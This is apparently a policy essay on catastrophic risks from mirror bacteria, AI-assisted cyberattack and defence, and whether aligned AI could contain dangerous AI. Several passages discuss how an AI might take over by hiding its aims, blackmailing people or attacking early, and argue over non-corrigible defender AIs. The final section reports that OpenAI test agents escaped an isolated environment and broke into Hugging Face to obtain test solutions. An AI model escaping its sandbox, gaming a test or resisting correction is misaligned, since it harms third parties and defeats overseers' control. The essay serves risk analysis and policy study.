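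Binding law covers only part of the problem. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids member states to develop biological agents that have no peaceful justification, which would include a mirror bacterium intended as a weapon. It does not stop a laboratory from making one in the hope of producing drugs. In the RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the US government to start work on legislation and treaties now because both take so long. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is drafting recommendations for governments. Its co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen, each serving in a personal capacity.

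### Why stopping was easy

Cuéllar and colleagues compare mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons. When governments proposed a UN commission on atomic energy in January 1946, the United States had already destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, and other countries wanted their own. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so no country has to give one up or relies on one for its defence.

Few people could attempt to build mirror bacteria. Most estimates put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, and Cuéllar and colleagues think a concerted effort to speed it up might cost $500 million to $1 billion. The work would also need chemists who can make large mirror molecules and biologists who can assemble cells from non-living parts. Glass says each group had hardly known how far the other had got.

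Not building mirror bacteria also sacrifices little. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking down mirror molecules, so drugs made from these molecules could last longer. Mirror bacteria might produce such drugs cheaply, but chemists can already make the molecules without them. Adamala could therefore give up the mirror cell and still pursue mirror chemistry. Even Bostrom, who thinks it unrealistic to give up technology in general, accepts this kind of narrow restraint.

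Unlike Bostrom's imagined Szilard, these scientists could also explain the danger without enabling anyone to build a mirror bacterium. But the warning might still interest a government looking for weapons. Kalra and colleagues list the false belief that mirror life could be a controllable weapon among the reasons somebody might pursue it.

### Doubts about the danger

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, thinks a mirror bacterium would struggle in a world full of food that its competitors could digest and it could not. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 authors, accepts that it would grow slowly, but replies that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that a slow-growing population still expands exponentially if its members reproduce faster than they die. Adamala and colleagues add that many ordinary bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live entirely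 on such nutrients in the laboratory. These points rebut the claim that a mirror bacterium would starve everywhere, but no one has tested how well one would compete in soil or seawater.

Other critics think warnings about mirror bacteria underrate the immune system. Dr Perrin, an immunologist, wanted a deeper discussion of how it might respond and of the many existing drugs, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Some scientists also point out that certain sugars on ordinary germs come in both mirror-image forms and that the immune system recognises both. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, once held a similar view because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps, in which immune cells must detect and seize an invader using receptors that are themselves handed. WHO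 expects only a few existing antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria. British government advisers have noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, kz24.news reports.

Alexander Titus, a commissioner on the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, calls mirror life a distraction from threats that people can measure. Zadeh connects the alarm with longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future matters greatly, which makes even unlikely extinctions a high priority. Coefficient Giving, which is sympathetic to that view, paid for some of Esvelt's research and helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the charity that now organises much of the debate and provides the secretariat for Carnegie's working group. These ties are a reason to want reviewers from outside the network, so the German committee's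 support counts for more than another endorsement from within it.

Even someone who thought mirror bacteria were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe might agree that their benefits were too small to justify building them. Suppose, as a generous illustration, that they would save 10,000 lives a year for a century by making drugs cheaper, or a million lives in total. A catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold, 15 per cent of humanity, would kill 1.2 billion people. The expected deaths would exceed the lives saved if the chance of such a catastrophe were greater than about 1 in 1,200.

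The same calculation could justify banning almost anything for which somebody can imagine a terrible outcome. Ellington asks whether people should have stopped the transistor because computers would lead to social media and harm young people's self-image. His objection is stronger against limits on precursor research, where the benefits are larger and each step adds less to the danger.

### Where to draw the line

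The sharpest disagreement is over the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble proteins in cells, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins more efficiently than chemists can. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has worked towards one for a decade, and wrote in 2025 that his laboratory was still years away. He thinks it would be a large step from a mirror ribosome to a living mirror cell, and warns against letting anxiety obscure how little anyone knows.

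Adamala would stop at the mirror ribosome, because she thinks the path from it to a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward. Her limit is stricter than a ban on a complete mirror genome or set of proteins, which the 2024 article singled out. Glass expects a working mirror ribosome would shorten the estimate of 10 to 30 years.

A mirror ribosome would matter more once somebody can build an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts, which nobody has yet done. The same method could then produce a mirror bacterium from mirror parts. Governments could in principle restrict the method rather than the mirror components, but it is valuable for basic science, and most people working on it have no interest in mirror life. Restricting the components would affect far fewer people, but it may fail if biologists learn to convert an ordinary bacterium into a mirror one step by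 step from the inside, a route Adamala and colleagues consider plausible.

John Evans, Craig Callender and colleagues have proposed points at which researchers would have to stop and deliberate. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a RAND scientist's reply in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that this would work for people who follow rules, but that legitimate laboratories must also avoid doing the expensive groundwork that people who want to kill everyone cannot do themselves. It therefore calls for a gap too wide for outlaws to cross, and accepts that some useful research might be lost. This argument supports Adamala's line if a mirror ribosome would take an outlaw most of the way, and a later line if Zhu is right about the remaining distance.

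Scientists know the most about that distance, but some have careers that depend on the answer, so Cuéllar and colleagues want ethicists, industry and civil society involved. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by founding members of the American government's biosecurity advisory board, notes that in earlier disputes over dangerous viruses, well-informed people often disagreed because they valued the risks and benefits differently. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London thinks funders and academic publishers are best placed to enforce a decision, since scientists need both. But Western funders could not enforce one on Zhu, so Kalra and colleagues put engagement with China first and warn that an agreement confined to American allies might provoke a race.

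### The Asilomar precedent

Biologists have paused research before. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. Scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and worked out conditions for resuming. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments, as a condition of its funding rather than as criminal law. Research resumed, and by 1982 American doctors could prescribe insulin made by engineered bacteria.

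The Asilomar meeting was less harmonious than its reputation suggests. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and the historian Luis Campos says participants began to set guidelines only after lawyers raised the question of liability. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, complained that his colleagues were delaying research because of dangers nobody could measure. The feared epidemics never came, so critics of the mirror-life campaign can cite Asilomar as a false alarm, though supporters can answer that a short pause did little lasting damage.

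A compromise was possible in 1975 because researchers could match the containment to the risk. In 2024, Adamala and colleagues rejected that solution for mirror bacteria because laboratories have accidents and somebody could fairly easily remove the safeguards from an existing bacterium. Evidence is also harder to obtain. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* quotes the record of a British government meeting in January 2025, which concluded that many of the risks would remain poorly understood unless mirror life came into being. Researchers can test how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules, as Adamala and colleagues encourage. Such tests could weaken or strengthen the case against building mirror bacteria, but they might never show that the whole organism was safe. A provisional decision not to build them could therefore last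 indefinitely.

### How anyone would know

A mirror-life project would be hard to hide from funders and colleagues because it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need specialists from several fields, who normally publish their results. Hiding one will become easier as the tools improve. If, for illustration, the cost started at $1 billion and halved every two years, it would be about $31 million after ten years and $1 million after twenty, roughly the size of an ordinary university grant.

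Suppliers could screen orders for mirror DNA, as some companies already do for ordinary DNA. Few customers now want mirror DNA in large quantities, but if mirror drugs succeed, many laboratories will have a good reason to buy the same ingredients, and suspicious orders will be harder to recognise.

A government could also cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, and the treaty still has no inspectorate. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs before the first mirror organism appears, which might also be when containment becomes impossible. They recommend monitoring and verification, along with open scientific collaboration, because secrecy would make rivals suspect the worst. They want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so.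 A second mirror bacterium would give no protection against the first, whereas countries built nuclear weapons partly to deter others that had them.

Detecting an escape would be difficult as well. The sewage monitoring that might reveal an engineered virus generally relies on natural enzymes to copy and read DNA, and these do not work on mirror DNA. The British meeting called for new screening methods, and chemists have begun to propose some that detect reversed molecules by their effect on light. These methods might show that somebody had broken the agreement, but by then the bacterium could already be in the soil.

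## Software attacks, where hardening may be enough

A software company can correct a flaw in every copy of its program that accepts updates, whereas nobody could remove a mirror bacterium from the soil. Once an engineer has written the correction, or patch, sending it to a billion machines costs little more than sending it to one, but each person who needs a respirator must have a separate one. Any program also contains a finite number of flaws, and no law of physics prevents people from finding them all.

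For some programs, engineers can prove mathematically that the code does what its specification says, which is called formal verification. The proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong, or if an employee gives his password to a stranger. The hardening ceiling for software is therefore below 100 per cent, but it is probably far higher than for cities under nuclear attack.

The means of launching a cyberattack are much harder to control than those of a biological or radiological attack. As Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a biological weapon takes a laboratory and a radiological one takes radioactive material, but somebody can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. Governments can guard uranium but cannot harden cities against nuclear weapons, whereas with software they have a better chance of protecting the target than of controlling the means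 of attack.

A successful cyberattack also usually does less direct damage than nuclear war or a new pathogen, although in principle it could cause a disaster in almost any other domain, according to Lohn (2025) in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. A power grid needs much better protection than a shop does. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers need only one success and choose when to strike, but defenders design the network and can observe what happens on it. He found no single answer to whether AI will help one side more.

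### A finite stock of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain why the advantage might change sides as both sides invest more. Their attacker wants zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers and users have not discovered. Suppose a program has N flaws, each unit of effort finds one of them on average, and the two sides search independently. If the attacker spends A units and the defender D, with neither above N, then

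expected zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)

The table applies this formula to a program with ten flaws.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days the attacker can expect with equal effort | Effort the attacker needs to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | no amount is enough |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort on both sides gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has already found most of those the attacker finds. If the defender finds all ten flaws, even an attacker with unlimited money has none left to exploit.

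A patch stops every attack that depends on the flaw it corrects, whereas missile defence needs a separate interceptor for each incoming missile. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model of missile defence, doubling the number of missiles on both sides doubles the number that get through.

The software model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table suggests, because each flaw the defender finds is more likely to be one the attacker could have used. AI tools may be making this overlap more common. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which another researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already found, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

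The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers create all the time. Suppose they add ten a year and defenders remove a fixed share of the total at the end of each year. If the share is half, the stock settles at 20 flaws before each clean-up and ten after it. If the share is 90 per cent, about one flaw remains after each clean-up. Defenders can therefore keep the stock very low, though never at zero, provided they search much faster than programmers make mistakes.

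The most doubtful assumption is that finding a flaw is enough to fix it. Someone still has to write a patch, and everyone who uses the program has to install it.

### The organisations that patch late

Murphy and Stone argue that the usual debate about attackers and defenders describes companies like Google, which employ many security specialists and can adopt new tools quickly. Most companies are what they call "trailing-edge organizations", with old software, few security staff and slow updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

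This neglect has been more reasonable than it looks. Skilled criminals are scarce, so they have concentrated on targets that pay well. Suppose breaking into a small firm earns a criminal $2,000 on average but takes $5,000 worth of skilled labour. Criminals leave the firm alone, and it saves money on security. If AI reduces the labour to $500, the firm becomes worth attacking even though its defences haven't changed. Murphy and Stone expect many such firms to spend more on security only after suffering substantial damage.

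Some owners have better reasons for delay. A hospital, for example, is right to test an update before installing it, because a patch can break the system it is supposed to protect. In April 2026, an update sent some Windows servers into a loop of restarts, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

Other machines will never get a patch because their makers no longer support them. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that in November 2026 SonicWall urged customers to replace an entire generation of its firewalls immediately. Some connected devices stay in use for 20 years. Makers can postpone the problem, as Microsoft did by extending free updates for Windows 10 to October 2027. According to Hackaday, that was probably the only way to avoid a meltdown across the internet. But the owner eventually has to pay for a new machine, so the fix, unlike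 a patch, can't be copied for free.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

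Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, supported the claim that something had changed. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the advance was not limited to one company. The ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are better evidence of what these models could do to a neglected network than to a well-guarded one.

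Within about a month, defenders at Anthropic and some 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It publishes a running count, which Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in May and Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November.

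| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog still tripled. The models had also found many more flaws than had been reported. By November Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real.

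Critics think even these figures overstate the project's results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates. Timing may explain part of the gap between 217 and 629, since VulnCheck had earlier noted that Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic asked people to trust its data without releasing the details.

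On either count, defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. The main exceptions were organisations that owned the code and so didn't have to persuade a busy volunteer that a stranger's report was genuine. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, and business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker Anthropic model already on general sale.

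Mozilla's success also suggests that Firefox still had many flaws before Mythos Preview searched it, though nobody knows how many remain. Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many in Firefox 150 as an earlier model had found in Firefox 148. If Mozilla had already removed nearly all the flaws, a better model would have found only a few more.

Microsoft's figures are similar. It fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its regular November release, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Administrators have to test and install all these patches, but they can start with the most urgent. Hackaday reports that researchers catalogued roughly 95,000 flaws worldwide in 2026, and that only about 200 of them were on the American government's list of flaws that attackers had used. The list helps administrators set priorities, though it can include only flaws that somebody noticed being used.

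### The adaptation buffer

Anthropic expected other companies to develop similar models soon, so its restrictions could only delay the spread of the capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that delay is the right aim. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability first appearing in a leading model and becoming widespread, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

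Toner was answering Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. She accepts their account of the danger but thinks their remedy would become steadily less effective. The cost of reaching any fixed level of AI ability falls fast, even though the best model keeps getting more expensive to train. A task that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years.

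AISI has measured part of this fall in cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. DeepSeek's model is also open-weight, so anyone can download it, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and DeepSeek cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI ability would similarly have to cover more and more people, while stopping fewer and fewer attacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* likewise attributes the partial success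 of real nuclear controls to the need for enriched uranium.

Toner therefore supports limited delays, such as keeping a new model private for a while, and better forecasts of which dangerous abilities are coming. She wants governments to use the time to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security and to plan for recovery after a major attack. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a related case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, because its spread becomes harder to control as the number of developers grows.

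### Whether four to seven months is enough

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long the buffer lasts for cyberattacks by comparing the best open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as models released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so the buffer was shrinking.

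If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later British and American test found Kimi K3 to be the best open-weight model so far, but still far behind the leading American models. Open-weight models may therefore take longer than usual to catch up with Mythos Preview.

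Four months is plenty of time to deal with one flaw in well-maintained software. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. Developers then usually wait about 45 days before publishing the details, which gives users time to update, so the whole process takes about two months. But the average presumably covers only flaws that already had patches. In May that was just 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported, and the rest will have taken longer.

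The backlog will not clear in seven months at or near the present rate. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of the flaws in Anthropic's count, or about 100 a month, while Anthropic sent them about 650 new reports a month. Even if the reports stopped, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years to patch, and maintainers would have to work more than six times as fast to finish in seven months. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because some reports are mistaken or trivial and Anthropic may not notice every fix.

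More help with writing patches could make a large difference. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches to users. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them. Customers who do so accept some risk of a faulty update in exchange for less time exposed to attack.

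A longer buffer helps less with the separate problem of installing patches. Publishing a patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw, and in November 2026 Google reported that at least one group of attackers no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. Once a patch is out, a company's safety depends on how quickly it installs it, however long the maintainers had to write it. The same month, the American government gave its agencies three days to fix an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already using. Most British businesses do not aim to install patches even within two weeks.

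Temporary restrictions can therefore give the makers of important software a valuable head start, but they will not protect an organisation that does not install patches. Permanent restrictions could protect such an organisation only if they held against a capability that gets cheaper every year, and they would not stop attackers who already have the skills. One suspected Chinese espionage group, for example, used a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before the company released a fix.

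For most organisations, a delay followed by faster patching looks better than permanent control, even though some will suffer expensive attacks in the meantime. Automatic updates would help those without security staff. Two-factor authentication and good records of network activity also help, because they do not depend on any one patch arriving in time. Power and water companies also need to be able to keep essential services running when their computers fail, since one successful attack on them could endanger many lives.

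Toner acknowledges that the buffer may not be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make models already in public hands much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she is not optimistic about humanity's chances. She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems more capable than their makers.

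## Whether aligned AI could defend against dangerous AI

An AI system more capable than its makers might attack without instructions and continue after they told it to stop. One hope is that another AI, at least as capable, could defend against it. The defender would have to be aligned, meaning it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. It could find software flaws, design vaccines and detect intruders much faster than people can. If that worked, societies could let AI spread and rely on aligned systems to contain the dangerous ones.

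The case against relying on this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many actors will eventually be able to build dangerous AI, and at least one of them will do so, by accident or on purpose.
2. Such an AI could use at least one catastrophic attack that has no passive defence.
3. A head start for aligned AI does not remove that attack.
4. Therefore somebody must either prevent people from building dangerous AI or intercept its attacks.

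The conclusion doesn't specify who should intercept attacks or how. A company can do it by refusing to print the DNA of a dangerous virus, and a police force can do it by reading everybody's messages. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still reject mass surveillance.

### How far the ability will spread

What a developer gets for its money depends on how much computation a dollar buys and how much performance that computation yields. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write this as

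p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where p is performance, i is the investment in dollars, fₕ converts dollars into computation and fₐ converts computation into performance. Hardware and algorithms both improve, so any given performance gets cheaper. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a model that recognised images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. This is close to what the separate trends predict. The computation available per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months, which together imply a 160-fold fall in four years.

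Suppose, as an illustration, that the same rates applied to a dangerous AI that cost $1 billion to train. If budgets stayed constant and everybody had the same algorithms, smaller developers would catch up after these delays:

| Developer's budget | Years until it can train the same AI |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.8 |
| $10 million | 3.6 |
| $1 million | 5.4 |
| $10,000 | 9.1 |

The delays could be longer, because the largest companies keep their best algorithms secret. They could also be far shorter if somebody steals a model or publishes one for download. In the British government's hacking tests, downloadable models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expects that whatever is possible on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop five years later, although he is much more hopeful about defence than most people who predict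 this.

The more doubtful half of the first premise is that somebody would build a dangerous AI. A careless developer could do so by accident, so this doesn't require Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. But careless developers would probably adopt alignment methods if these were cheap and easy, because they have little use for an AI that ignores instructions. Malicious developers would remain, and an AI that obeyed them would be just as dangerous to everybody else.

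### One weak domain is enough

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) describes two ways an AI might try to take over. In one, it becomes part of the economy and perhaps the armed forces, hides its aims, gathers resources and strikes only when it is likely to win. In the other, a less capable AI attacks early, perhaps because it expects its makers to replace it within months. It might disable power grids, blackmail people or try to get someone to synthesize a known pathogen.

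Against either kind, several imperfect layers of defence can be effective together. If three independent layers each miss 20 per cent of attacks, only 0.8 per cent get through all three. But an AI could try different kinds of attack. If it tries six, each against three such layers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.992⁶, or about 5 per cent. If the defences against one of the six stop only half of all attempts, the chance rises to about 52 per cent, and even perfect defences against the other five would only lower it to 50 per cent.

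Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem" says that an AI defeats the whole defence if it can win in one domain where winning is enough to take over. Stated this way, the theorem is true almost by definition. The dispute is over whether any such domain exists, and Barten and Martin rate the candidates as follows.

| Domain | Balance today | What AI could add to attack | What AI could add to defence |
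|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Rapid design of new pathogens | Faster detection, and countermeasures made in many places |
| Software | Moderately favours attack | Automatic discovery of flaws, and AI that copies itself | Formal verification and automatic patching |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Propaganda on a large scale | Checking of claims and sources |
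| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to one person's weaknesses | AI advisers that detect manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on the context | New weapons and better drones | Surveillance, stronger infrastructure, lasers |
| Economic power | Uncertain | Money from legal and illegal business | Aligned AI that takes the profitable roles first |

Barten and Martin call these ratings speculative and used AI to help write parts of the post. The rating for biology is too pessimistic for a disease like early COVID-19, but it fits one as contagious as measles. The rating "depends on the context" is too generous to defenders against nuclear missiles, while the balance in software could still shift in the defender's favour. Barten and Martin point out that the economic defence has a gap, because law-abiding AIs cannot take over theft from AIs that break the law.

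The idea of hardening applies least well to persuasion. An AI could get past a locked door by persuading an official to open it. Nobody can patch people the way they patch software, and it is unclear whether an AI adviser could protect someone who already trusts the wrong source.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that if AI spreads to everyone, defensive technology would have to block every weapon of mass destruction, and they do not expect it to. They argue that deterrence could not fill the gaps because it would not stop suicide terrorists. They concede that defensive technology could still avert some disasters. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development.

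History gives some reason to doubt that a decisive attack is coming. Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that the balance has stayed fairly stable despite enormous changes in technology, perhaps because every attacker is also a defender. For example, an invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to protect his own computers. One reader replied that death rates had still swung by several orders of magnitude, and that a large enough swing would kill everyone even if the balance later returned. Tabarrok's explanation may also fit AI badly, because an AI with copies on thousands of stolen servers might have very little to defend, unlike a country with cities to lose.

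The second premise requires nothing more exotic than a virus as contagious as measles and much deadlier. But an AI that has designed such a virus still needs a person or a machine to make it, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that controls on laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA could stop the attack at that stage, even when the knowledge is widely available.

### What a head start is worth

The improvements that let small developers catch up also help the largest ones move further ahead. By the time a company with $10 million can train last year's most dangerous model, a company with $1 billion should have a better one. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest investors to encounter each dangerous capability first and to have a stronger model when that capability spreads. That gives them time to warn governments and build defences, as Anthropic tried to do for software with Project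 Glasswing.

This advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much now by having the best one. If a dangerous skill also has a ceiling, followers catch up once the leader reaches it. A leader with a hundred times the computing power can still run far more copies of its model. The extra copies are very useful for checking code, which they can divide among themselves, but they do not make a vaccine trial finish a hundred times sooner.

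A better model may also be of little use where the attack is easier than the defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that even a very good AI for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped design. They consider the spread of AI in biology a possible exception to their general advice, because it might be unacceptably risky even with no performance ceiling.

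The third premise is therefore false as a general rule, though it may be true of the attacks that matter most. A leader can use its head start to patch software, but factories would still need time to make a vaccine and clinics would need time to give it. The leader could reduce even the danger from a pathogen by helping to supply the world with good respirators and air filters in advance, but that takes money, buyers and several years' notice, and a more intelligent AI would shorten only part of the work.

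All of this assumes that the leader controls its own AI. Advanced models that are hard to control are also hard to use for defence, and a leader that slows down to make its models safe gives up some of its lead. Even if every leading company refused to deploy a kind of model it recognised as uncontrollable, others could build one a few years later.

### Whether people would let a good AI act

An aligned AI might be able to stop a dangerous one but not do so because the people in charge of it say no. This is an important part of the case that Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can. Byrnes thinks that powerful good AGIs would fail in many scenarios for four reasons: attack is often easier than defence, people would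 not trust them enough, they would have limited resources, and somebody has to prevent bad AGIs from arising.

These reasons reinforce one another. If attack is easier than defence, the defender needs more resources than the attacker, so people have to give more money, computers and authority to an AI they don't fully trust. If defence is hopeless once a dangerous AGI exists, an aligned AI has to act earlier, against people who haven't attacked anybody. For example, a company's AI might learn that a university is about to finish training a dangerous model. The surest response would be to break into the university's computers and delete the model, but a responsible company would hardly allow that, particularly when its AI might be mistaken.

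Distrust has been less of an obstacle when an AI protects its owner's systems, as with Canonical's AI-written patches. Letting an AI act on someone else's property is a much larger step, and the law mostly forbids it.

An AI that is trying to take over can break the law, whereas the owners of a defensive AI would have to answer for what it did. Barten and Martin consider which kinds of organisation might run a defensive AI. A security company could protect its clients but do little beyond their servers. The police could act only in their own country and only after somebody had broken the law, so they could not stop an AI that gained power by lawful persuasion. An army could act abroad but would risk starting a war, as would a secret service if anyone discovered its operations. An AI that had taken over the functions of a state could do the most, but people would have to trust it with nearly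 everything.

A defender that obeys the law also has advantages, because it can openly hire people, buy computers, warn the public and ask governments for help. A parliament could also give defensive AI wider powers, though these might threaten citizens. For example, Pilz and colleagues write that protecting people from manipulation by AI might mean monitoring their private conversations, so an aligned defender could need the surveillance it was supposed to make unnecessary.

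Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem, and thinks only extreme options remain. People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating an AGI. They could build friendly AGIs that are not corrigible (humans cannot correct them or switch them off) and let these AGIs defend the world as they see fit. Or they could build an enormous defence against all AGIs after one had caused a catastrophe.

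He thinks all of these are unlikely to happen, because safe and powerful AGI is hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use it aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could be disastrous. A non-corrigible defender is especially risky, because nobody could fix its goals if they were slightly wrong, and it would be strong enough to defeat every rival. Waiting for a catastrophe works only if it is bad enough to change people's minds but mild enough for them to survive.

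Byrnes's list of options seems incomplete if controls on DNA, laboratories and similar inputs can stop most of the worst attacks. These controls would eventually fail against an AI that could build its own laboratories or persuade people to build them. But they might work for years against a less capable AI, and running them does not require a powerful AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents carried out a real attack that nobody had ordered. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had weakened the safeguards that normally make them refuse such tasks. The models worked in an isolated environment where they could do little more than install software packages through an internal server. OpenAI (2026) reports that they found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and moved through the company's research network to a machine with internet access.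 They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws.

The agents acted together. OpenAI later called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, CyberScoop reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. |
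| 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its own models were responsible. |

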